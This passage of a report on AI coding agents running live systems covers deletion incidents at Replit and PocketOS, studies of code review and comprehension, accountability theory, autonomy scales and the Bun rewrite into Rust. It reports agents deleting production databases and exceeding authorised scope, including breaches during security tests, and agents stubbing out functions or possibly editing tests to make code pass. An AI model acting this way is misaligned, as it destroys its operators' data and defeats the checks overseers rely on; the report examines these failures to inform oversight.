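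A lack of knowledge also contributed. A colleague who wasn't there that night later explained that the copying program normally waits silently, so the engineer had no reason to erase anything again. GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the backups because "there was no ownership", and one of its remedies was to assign an owner for the durability of its data.

GitLab chose to focus more on making mistakes easy to undo than on blocking dangerous commands. It also changed the text on engineers' screens to show more clearly which server they were using.

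| Case | Permissions | Authorisation | What a competent owner would probably have done | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Delete the live records | Change nothing | Stopped and asked about the empty results | Data recovered |
| AWS | More than Amazon intended | Resolve an issue, with unclear limits | Looked for a repair that kept the service running | Service restored after about 13 hours |
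| PocketOS | Delete anything in the Railway account | Do a routine task in staging | Left the volume alone and asked about the credentials | Data recovered, after a weekend of disruption |
| GitLab | Erase either server | Erase the standby server | Checked the server's name first | About six hours of data lost |

More capable models can also exceed their authorisation. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Reuters summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

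### How common is this kind of harm?

These incidents show that agents can destroy live systems, but not how often they do. We can't calculate a rate because there are no public figures for how many destructive actions agents took or how many times they worked with access to a live system.

Collections of incidents can't supply them. They depend heavily on press coverage, and reporters are more likely to cover a nine-second deletion followed by a confession than an attempt that a permission check blocked. Databases of AI incidents also leave out deletions by people, so they can't be used to compare agents with people. Some entries are also unreliable. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which an AI system generated three days after the event, lists "significant data loss", although Railway says it recovered everything.

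The best-known research on software delivery comes from DORA, a Google Cloud programme that has surveyed developers for more than a decade. DORA uses two measures of instability (RedMonk, 2025). The change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, and the rework rate is the share that were unplanned and made because of a problem in production. In 2024, DORA stopped counting the time to restore service as a measure of stability, so a team whose deployments fail more often can look less stable even if it now recovers within minutes.

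Google (2025) surveyed developers worldwide in June and July 2025 and found that teams that used more AI had less stable delivery, as they had the year before. According to TechTarget, AI use was no longer associated with slower delivery. Google Cloud (2025) suggests that with AI, some teams produce changes faster than their testing and other controls can handle.

That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. Developers reported their own teams' results, and teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, for example by releasing riskier features. The survey is also more than a year old, and it covered AI use in general rather than agents with access to live systems.

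DORA published another report in 2026, on the return on investment in AI. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), the report warns that productivity may fall at first, partly because developers need more time to check AI-generated code. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a personal blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), says that the change failure rate in the report's model rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. This figure is second-hand and was modelled, not measured, but even a small rise in the failure rate can matter when volume grows. A team that goes from 100 deployments a month at the 5% rate to 200 at the 6% rate would have 12 failures a month instead of 5.

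The same post claims that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, gives almost the same figure for incidents per pull request, 242.7%, in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, based on data from its own tools. If both of the post's figures described the same teams, their number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. The figures may cover different teams or use different kinds of average. Either way, Faros' customers aren't a random sample of companies, and Faros benefits from alarming results because it sells a way to monitor quality.

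Records from a single company avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

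Quality did not fall sharply. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature, whether after one week or two. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the share of unmerged work rose from 9% to 15%.

Review changed much more. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. The company had changed how it decided what to merge, so a stable merge rate is weak evidence of stable quality.

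The study by He and colleagues rules out only a sudden drop in quality, because counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. It also misses the kind of harm in this section's three incidents. Cursor's agent deleted the PocketOS database with a direct command to Railway, without opening a pull request, so a company with a low revert rate could still lose its data this way.

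According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify's monthly merged changes have more than doubled. The company has reviewed its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks in response.

A team needs a long record without destructive actions to rule out rare disasters. If it has had none in 3,000 agent sessions with access to a live system, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000 sessions, assuming that the sessions carry similar risks. At 50 sessions a day, that takes two months. The true rate could still be one in 10,000, which at the same pace would mean an average of nearly two destructive actions a year.

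## Who answers for a system an agent runs

When people argue about who is to blame for an agent damaging a live system, they often confuse causal responsibility, legal liability and accountability. Suppose an agent removes the delay from the marketplace's payout job and the bank pays 200 sellers twice. Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed to the double payments, including the agent's edit, the bank's slow list of reference numbers and the former engineer's uninformative commit message.

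Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or a penalty. The marketplace would normally bear the loss from the double payments, though it might recover part of it from the bank if their contract allows. Accountability can fall on someone else. For example, the head of payments might have to explain the double payments to the board and correct them, despite not having caused them or owing anyone money.

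An agent can clearly cause harm, and at present the law doesn't make it pay. Whether it could be accountable is less obvious.

### Can an agent be accountable?

The argument that it can't runs as follows:

1. An accountable party must be able to bear consequences and make amends, and must still be there when people want an explanation.
2. An agent bears no consequences.
3. An agent has no standing to make amends.
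4. Another version may replace the agent before anyone asks it to explain.
5. So an agent can't be accountable.

*No One to Blame* (2026) gives two reasons for premise 2. The first is that an AI system may lack legal personhood, in which case nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. The second is that it has no concept of punishment and cannot learn from sanctions. The second reason is partly too strong, because developers can train a model on its failures and a team can withdraw its permissions, and both may prevent a repeat. But the risk of losing her job also makes an engineer careful beforehand, and there is little reason to think that an agent has a similar motive.

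Companies don't feel punishment either, yet the law holds them to account because they own property and have directors. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends developing ways to hold an AI that can do significant harm, or an associated entity such as its owner, accountable. A law might require every agent to have a deposit for compensating its victims, but whoever deployed the agent would provide the money and so have the reason to prevent harm. Premise 2 is therefore true today, though partly because of laws that could change.

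Premise 3 is less convincing than it looks, because an agent could identify the 200 sellers, draft the letters and request the money back. It has no money of its own and can promise only what the company has authorised, but a human engineer wouldn't repay $60,000 from her salary either. The more important difference is that the board can question the engineer about what she knew and why she acted, whereas an agent's account of its own reasons is poor evidence, as the confessions at Replit and PocketOS showed.

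Premise 4 is the weakest. The engineer who added the delay has left too, and organisations deal with departures by attaching duties to a post. They could do the same for agents if they kept the logs and recorded which model was running. But a new head of payments can refuse the post if she thinks the system is unsafe, while a company can switch models without anyone accepting responsibility for the system.

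### Does that forbid an agent to run a system?

Even if present agents can't be accountable, a company may still let one run a system. Companies let autoscalers add and remove servers overnight, though autoscalers aren't accountable. Lack of accountability would disqualify agents only if whoever runs a system also had to answer for it.

Organisations often divide these roles. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) raises the questions of who allowed an action, who judges its result reliable enough, and who bears the remaining responsibility for its consequences. At the marketplace, these people could be the product manager, a reviewer and the head of payments. An agent that can't be accountable can't be an owner in the full sense, but it could do most of an owner's work if a person answered for it.

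In 2004, Andreas Matthias questioned whether any person could fairly answer for what a learning machine does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument that the manufacturer can't foresee what such a machine will do and therefore lacks the control that responsibility requires. On this view, society must either ban these machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what they do.

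A company that deploys a coding agent knows that some of the agent's changes will be wrong, and it decides what the agent may access. The company can reasonably object that it can't predict which changes will be wrong, but the law can make people pay for harm they didn't foresee in detail, as many countries do with dog owners.

That does more to settle who pays for harm than who prevents it. Later philosophers divided Matthias's gap into four, which *AUDITA* (2026) lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The last concerns whether people know they have a duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it. Naming an engineer as the owner of the payout job gives the board someone to blame, but she can't fulfil that duty if she has no time to look at the system.

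### The named owner as a crumple zone

A named human owner usually still answers for the system. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines four experienced developers, who all keep responsibility for outcomes with the human but do so in different ways. Armin Ronacher reviews every line as if he had written it. Peter Steinberger reads little of the code but keeps track of how the whole system fits together. Ronacher's workload grows with every change an agent makes, while Steinberger's depends more on how often the design changes.

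Vendors also influence who answers for an agent's work. Treude (2026) writes in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* that the terms of service of coding tools define accountability in practice, but he considers those terms poorly suited to autonomous agents.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified a danger in naming a person to answer for a system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

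One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that the system had told a valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which happened after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but they suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where the autopilot normally flew the plane.

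Elish's point is easy to misuse, because the person nearest to an accident sometimes did have control. For example, Crane could have kept a recent copy of PocketOS's data elsewhere. It helps to ask what the person could have known and stopped. An engineer who chose an agent's permissions and had time to check them can fairly answer for that choice. But she is a crumple zone if her manager lists her as the owner of a service that agents change 50 times a day and she can neither read the changes nor slow them down.

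### The practice that automation removes

Even an owner with full authority may be unable to take over when the agent fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks that the designers couldn't automate. The operators also have to watch the automatic system and take control when something goes wrong.

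Taking control requires skill, and skill declines without use. The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which she used to build while controlling it herself. People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

The operator may also be unable to check the automatic system's decisions as they happen. If the computer can consider more factors than a person can, and do it faster, she can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

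Bainbridge adds that the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand and rely on skills that their successors won't have. Likewise, most of the people who review agents' code today learned by writing and repairing their own, and a company that hires engineers only to supervise agents may take years to notice what skills they lack. She recommended that operators practice, either by running the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or by using a simulator. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

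Software is more forgiving than an aircraft in some ways, because an engineer can often pause the agent, return to an earlier version and think. She can also ask a second agent to explain the code. However, *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts, reports a concern that a plausible AI explanation may not leave a person with lasting understanding.

### How people review agents' changes

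A human owner can answer for agents' changes only if somebody looks at them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and another 22.7% had been reviewed only by agents. People had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

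This doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human ones. A maintainer may also read a change and merge it without commenting. But about 26% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human requests.

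Reviewers at companies can have trouble keeping up with pull requests. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common. The volume of pull requests there more than tripled from early 2025 while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

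In the same study, changes labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same developers' other changes of similar size, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a different result from 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Review took more effort in both studies, though they measured it differently.

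Open-source maintainers face a related problem, since strangers can send them as much code as they like. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed over two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects. It used data from before 2025 to forecast what would have happened without widespread AI assistance. Among people who contributed only once, the share of pull requests that maintainers merged was 18.18% below the forecast. Other changes in 2025 could also explain the gap, but the maintainers' own accounts are consistent with AI being a cause. In January 2026 the cURL project stopped paying rewards for reports of security bugs, after the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

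If a named owner's service receives 50 changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, she would need eight hours and twenty minutes a day to review them all. She could review only the risky changes if she had a reliable way to recognise them. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, the Mozilla.ai essay, accepts that an engineer who reviews AI code carefully still owns it, but warns that a company under pressure to ship quickly will treat review as a formality.

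### What developers understand of code they delegated

An owner who approves code has to understand it well enough to repair it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot and, for a third task, read only the description. The experimenter then planted four faults in each of the two methods and five in a prepared solution to the third task. Participants didn't know in advance that they would have to search for faults.

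| Code | Faults found | Time spent searching | Found faults that participants recognised from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59.3% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | Not applicable |

The participants understood the chatbot's code less well than their own but much better than a stranger's. Using the chatbot saved them about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search, so it was worthwhile on these tasks if the missed faults didn't matter. Those who relied heavily on generated code and copied the task description into the chatbot, an approach one participant described as "tests pass, zap, done," did worse.

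These were single methods, fresh in everyone's mind, and the tool was a fairly small chat model, whereas coding agents take over more of the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it, and then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

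The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which researchers usually call a large difference. They did little better than the other group at adding features, even though they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that starting code, the agent's users did worse than the other group.

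The second task is a small version of the takeover Bainbridge described, and its results suggest that a few minutes of reviewing an agent's edits are poor preparation for working without it. But the students had no reason to study the code beforehand, the agent used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and some of the questions tested memory more than understanding. The agent's users also did worse on questions about purpose, though, and an owner who can't explain what a function is for is in more trouble than one who has to look up its name.

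Oertel and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments. In one with 52 developers, those who learned a programming library with AI help scored lower on a later quiz. In another with 15, GitHub Copilot improved performance but not understanding, although people who checked its work often understood more. The third, with 21, found no major difference. None followed an engineer through months of delegation, and the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge might take that long to appear.

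*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes teams that knowingly accept working code before anyone can explain it. When a bug appears, some of them ask an agent to diagnose and fix it, and rely on tests to check the fix. An owner in such a team can still decide whether to switch the system off, but she can't tell the board why it failed without trusting the agent's explanation.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* recommends that reviewers ask about the reasoning and assumptions behind a change, to check people's understanding as well as the code. For the payout job, the reviewer would ask whoever submitted the change why the delay was there. The change isn't ready if they answer that the agent said the delay was unnecessary.

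### What institutions require

Amazon reportedly tried to strengthen review in March 2026, after the outages on its retail site. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior vice president Dave Treadwell had announced in an email that more senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement, and its public statement also denies it. The email may have described a plan that Amazon dropped or limited to certain teams, but the published evidence doesn't settle this.

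Such a rule would give the decision to someone more likely to know why the delay exists. It would also send more work to the people with the least spare time, and a senior engineer who approved 40 changes a day would mostly be approving them without a proper review.

Every change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line. It requires the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code, add the line personally and take full responsibility for the contribution.

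The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers may ask for an explanation, and may reject a series of changes without detailed review if the contributor doesn't understand it. This puts the work of checking on the person who used the agent. However, Sasha Levin promised to write down the policy on AI assistants after a maintainers' meeting in 2025 but didn't commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The rules also cover only contributions to the kernel, so they don't settle who answers for a system that runs Linux, such as a bank's server.

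The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, avoid trusting its output too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that fully met these duties would avoid much of what Elish described, because a person with no real control wouldn't qualify as an overseer.

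The high-risk class includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A program that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents is one example. The duties for this class were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review). Even then, many coding agents will probably fall outside them. An agent that edits the marketplace's payout job, for example, isn't a safety component.

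A bank's payment service comes under a different law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. (Its acronym is DORA, but it is unrelated to Google's DORA survey programme.) Article 5 makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing its technology risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge of that risk up to date. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for complying with the law, so a bank can't pass this duty to an agent's vendor by contract.

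The act has no special rules for coding agents. Directors won't read the pull requests, but they control the budget and can slow the agents down or pay for more reviewers, which an engineer on the rota usually can't do. Making directors responsible gives them a reason to ask whether the named owner of the payment service can do the job.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives non-binding advice on using AI in industrial control, where software operates pumps, valves and power lines. The American and Australian cyber agencies published it with partners that include Britain's and Germany's. It recommends keeping people involved in decisions, designing systems so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations, and not letting language models make safety decisions. It also warns that staff who depend on AI may lose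 the manual skills they need when it fails. At the marketplace, an engineer could guard against this by running the payout job without the agent one night every quarter, using only the written instructions, and noting each step she couldn't complete.

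## How much can be handed over, and when

Handing the payout job to an agent is less risky if an engineer still runs it by hand once a quarter, because that engineer could take it back. The marketplace could also hand over only part of the work. It could let an agent read the job's logs but not edit its code, or edit the code but not decide what to work on next. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person must approve, check or take over, and a company can set it separately for each kind of action.

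### Two scales of autonomy

An agent that can only read can leak data or slow a system down, but it can't break the payout job. A proposal has no effect until somebody uses it. At the next two levels, the agent makes changes that a person approves beforehand, then changes that a person reviews afterwards. At the last level, the agent sets priorities, deciding what the system needs.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's scale for incident work, which runs from L0 (manual) to L4. At L1, software monitors and investigates, and a person decides what to do and does it. At L2, an agent carries out the repair once a person has approved it. At L3, it acts without approval in specific, well-defined scenarios. At L4, it plans several steps, monitors their effects, changes the plan if necessary and keeps working until the service is stable.

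OpenAI's guide for engineering teams is organized by phase of work, from planning to maintenance, rather than by level. For each phase, it lists what to delegate, what engineers should review and what they own. During an incident, for example, agents search the logs and propose urgent fixes, while engineers check the diagnosis and approve the repair. Critical decisions stay with engineers, especially in new kinds of incidents.

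| Kind of action | Example from the payout job | Google's scale | OpenAI's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Find the slowest payments | L1 | Delegate |
| Proposing | Draft a change to the retry code | L1 | Delegate, then review |
| Changing with approval | Release the change once an engineer agrees | L2 | Review |
| Changing with later review | Release the change, which an engineer reads the next day | L3, or L4 for a whole incident | Engineers keep the final review and merge |
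| Setting priorities | Decide whether faster payouts matter more than a new tax report | Not on the scale | Own |

Ownership would begin somewhere above L4 on Google's scale. An L4 agent has the duties of an on-call engineer for one incident, while people still decide how reliable the service must be and what the agent may act on. In OpenAI's guide, engineers own part of every phase, even documentation, where they are responsible for anything that carries legal risk. An agent could therefore reach the top of Google's scale without owning anything in OpenAI's sense.

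### The case for checks instead of understanding

People who favour wide delegation point out that nobody understands every change to a large system even now. Reviewers read code to predict what it will do, and their predictions are often wrong. Tests and gradual releases let a team observe what the code does, and these methods work equally well whether a person or an agent wrote it.

The harm from a fault is roughly the number of errors it would cause per hour at full release, multiplied by the share of users who have the new version and by the hours before it is rolled back. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and a faulty change makes 1% of them fail. If everyone gets the change and nobody notices for a day, 240,000 requests fail. If 1% of users get it and an automatic rollback removes it after ten minutes, about 17 fail. If one request in a thousand normally fails, those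 users would see about two failures in that time anyway, so 17 is enough to trigger the rollback without anyone having to understand the change.

Lopopolo (2026) argues in *Harness engineering* that when agents produce far more changes than people can read, fixing a mistake takes little effort, while waiting holds up a lot of work. A team can also turn the lesson from a mistake into an automatic rule that applies to every later change, whereas a reviewer can apply it only to the changes she reads. Papapanagiotou and colleagues agree that people can't review four to ten times as much code line by line, and expect tired reviewers to approve it unread. They want engineers to review designs and intentions instead, and a separate agent to write the tests.

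*Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026) recommends giving agents only as much autonomy as the checks can keep under control. It compares these checks to back pressure, the resistance that controls a flow.

The argument works for faults that quickly show up in a number somebody monitors and that a rollback can repair. If the faulty change affected one request in 100,000, the small release would produce two or three extra failures in a day, among about 240 ordinary ones, so automatic rollback would never start. The payout job's double payments would also go undetected, because the bank accepted them all. Better checks could catch both faults, but somebody has to know what to check, as with the hidden tests that improved agents' work in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

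### The Bun port

Bun is a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which developers manage much of the memory by hand. Memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner estimated that three engineers working on nothing else would need a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines.

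In May 2026, AI agents rewrote Bun in Rust in 11 days under Sumner's supervision. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Sumner has an interest in the project's success because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. But his account is unusually specific about what went wrong.

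The agents had an unusually complete definition of correct behaviour, because the old version already did what the new one had to do. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they don't depend on the language Bun is written in, and they make over a million checks. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. Two other agents looked for faults in each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it.

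Sumner made the important decisions. He chose Rust and decided to translate everything at once, as literally as possible, leaving improvements for later. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. About two minutes into the full run, agents began interfering with one another's work through git commands, so he banned those commands. When some agents later replaced functions with empty stand-ins to get the code to compile, he changed the reviewers' instructions to stop such workarounds. Before merging, he read much of the code and confirmed that the tests had run.

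The computing for Bun's Rust rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely expects other migrations to succeed if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a large enough budget. Few old systems have both such an engineer and such a test suite.

By 8 July, Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, Rust removed an internal check from the release version, along with a necessary step written inside it. The fault didn't appear in the debugging version. In another, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Bun crashed on some real projects that needed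 more.

Critics also claimed some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test, but that doesn't rule out edits to existing tests.

The team released the port in stages, first offering a test version to volunteers. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". But Claude Code exercises only the parts of Bun that it uses, so its wide release didn't test the rest.

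Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, has provided some independent evidence of improvement. It had a script that made the last Zig version use more and more memory, passing 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds. The Rust version stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds.

*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. Some of that time went into new features. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen), a long-time user's complaint from just before the release, lists a series of missed release dates and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests. Later updates fixed 202 issues in September (*Bun v1.4.1*, Jarred, 2026) and 166 in October (*Bun v1.4.3*, Sumner, 2026), but these totals don't show how many of these issues the port caused.

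The port was an enormous but bounded task. A literal translation of the payout job would keep the 30-second delay, even if no agent or engineer knew why it was there. Changing what a system does requires knowledge that copying it doesn't, and at Bun the person with that knowledge supervised the work.

### A product written by agents

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI let agents change what the system did. Starting from an empty codebase in August 2025, the agents wrote an internal software product, including its tests, documentation and monitoring tools. After five months, the product had hundreds of users and about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team began with three engineers and grew to seven.

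Human review was optional, and agents often merged their own pull requests. OpenAI's guide for customers, however, leaves the final review and the merge to engineers.

The team built the product so that agents could check it. An agent could start a separate copy of the application for each change, click through it in a browser and read its logs. This let it test requirements such as starting up in under 800 milliseconds. Automatic rules limited which parts of the code could depend on which others, and their error messages included instructions for fixing violations.

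The engineers also moved what they knew into the codebase, including decisions made in chat, because the agents couldn't see it anywhere else. A single large instruction file had failed because it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

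People still decided what to build, turned users' complaints into testable requirements and judged the results. At first they also spent every Friday removing what they called "AI slop", because agents copied the bad patterns already in the code along with the good ones. Agents now do most of this cleaning, following rules that the engineers chose.

Lopopolo gives no figures for faults or outages, so his account shows that the product was usable but not how reliable it was. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether the design of such a system will stay coherent over years. The product's developers could also write down their reasons from the first day, an advantage that the payout job lacks. Osmani expects older systems to be much harder, since much of what people need to know about them comes from past failures and isn't in the code. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Lopopolo's post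 on Martin Fowler's website, doubts that tools and rules can replace all of a developer's experience, and suggests using them to direct people's attention where it matters most.

### What should set the level

The expected loss from a change depends on the chance that it is faulty, the chance that the checks miss the fault, and the harm the fault does before someone undoes the change. The owner also has to count any harm that nobody can undo.

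Five factors affect how much can be handed over. Reversibility determines how much harm remains after the team has found a fault. Blast radius determines how many people the fault affects, and speed of detection determines how long it affects them. The quality of verification determines how many faults get past the checks. Written contextual knowledge reduces the number of faults and improves the checks, because a check for double payments is easier to write if a document says that they once happened.

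The table applies these to three changes. The last one comes after the marketplace has moved all its sellers to the new database.

| | Clinic: stop removing accents from names | Marketplace: shorten the retry delay | Marketplace: delete the old seller database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Restore the code in a minute | Recover about half of the money | None once the backups expire |
| Blast radius | Some texts and labels | About 200 sellers a night | Potentially every seller |
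| Speed of detection | Hours | Days | Possibly months |
| Verification | Print a label and look at it | Tests with a simulated bank that lacks the fault | Comparison of the two databases |
| Written knowledge | Barely needed | Missing | A migration plan that may be out of date |
| Suitable level | Change with later review | Approval by someone who has asked the finance team | Approval, then a waiting period |

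A good score on one row doesn't always make up for a bad one on another. Excellent tests wouldn't justify letting an agent delete the old database on its own, because a single fault the tests missed could do permanent damage.

A company can also change the rows by adding safeguards. With the minute-by-minute check against the bank's record, only a few sellers would be paid twice, rather than 200, and later review might then be enough for most changes to the payout job. A 48-hour delay before deletions take effect, like the one that would have saved PocketOS's database, gives the company time to cancel them.

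### What a review is worth

In an invented example, a team makes 1,000 changes a year, and 40 of them (4%) are faulty. Automated checks catch 95% of the faults, so 2 reach production. If an engineer also reviews every change, at $200 each, the checks and review together catch 99%, and an average of 0.4 faults reach production. The review costs $200,000 a year and stops 1.6 faults, so it pays for itself if those faults would have cost more than $125,000 each.

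Review therefore costs $200,000 a year and prevents 1.6 faults, or $125,000 per fault prevented. If an escaped fault costs less than that on average, the team would save money by skipping review. Most faults in most software cost far less, which is a serious argument for wide delegation.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch four out of five faults that pass every automated check. They may do much worse, because faulty code that passes the tests often looks right to a person too. Osmani cites a Wharton study in which nearly three-quarters of people accepted an AI's answer when it was wrong. If reviewers caught only one in five of these faults, they would prevent 0.4 a year, and review would pay only if a fault cost more than $500,000.

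Faults can also arrive together. An agent that misunderstands how the company stores dates may repeat the mistake in 20 changes before anyone notices. A team with 20 escaped faults in one year and none in the next nine has the same average as a team with two every year. But 20 faults at once can overwhelm the people on call and make it hard to find a safe version to return to, so together they may do much more damage than 20 separate ones.

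Irreversible faults distort this calculation most. Suppose 99 out of 100 escaped faults cost $10,000 each, and the other one destroys records and costs $20 million. The average is about $210,000, high enough that the team should review its changes. But even without review, such a disaster would happen only about once in 50 years, so the team would have an 82% chance of going ten years without one. Judging by its own records, an escaped fault would then seem to cost $10,000, and review would seem a waste of money.

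The team could instead review only the changes that might do permanent damage. Suppose these make up a tenth of all changes and contain a tenth of the escaped faults, including every fault that could cause a disaster.

| | 100 dangerous changes | 900 other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review per year | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Faults prevented per year | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Average cost of a fault | About $2 million | $10,000 |
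| Expected saving per year | About $321,000 | $14,400 |

Reviewing the dangerous changes saves about 16 times what it costs, but most of the money spent reviewing the other 900 is wasted. To review only the dangerous changes, an owner has to recognise them, and the ticket to remove the payout job's delay looked like one of the 900. Sorting changes by what they touch would help, because any change to code that moves money or deletes records could then go to a reviewer, however small the edit.

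### Handing over in stages

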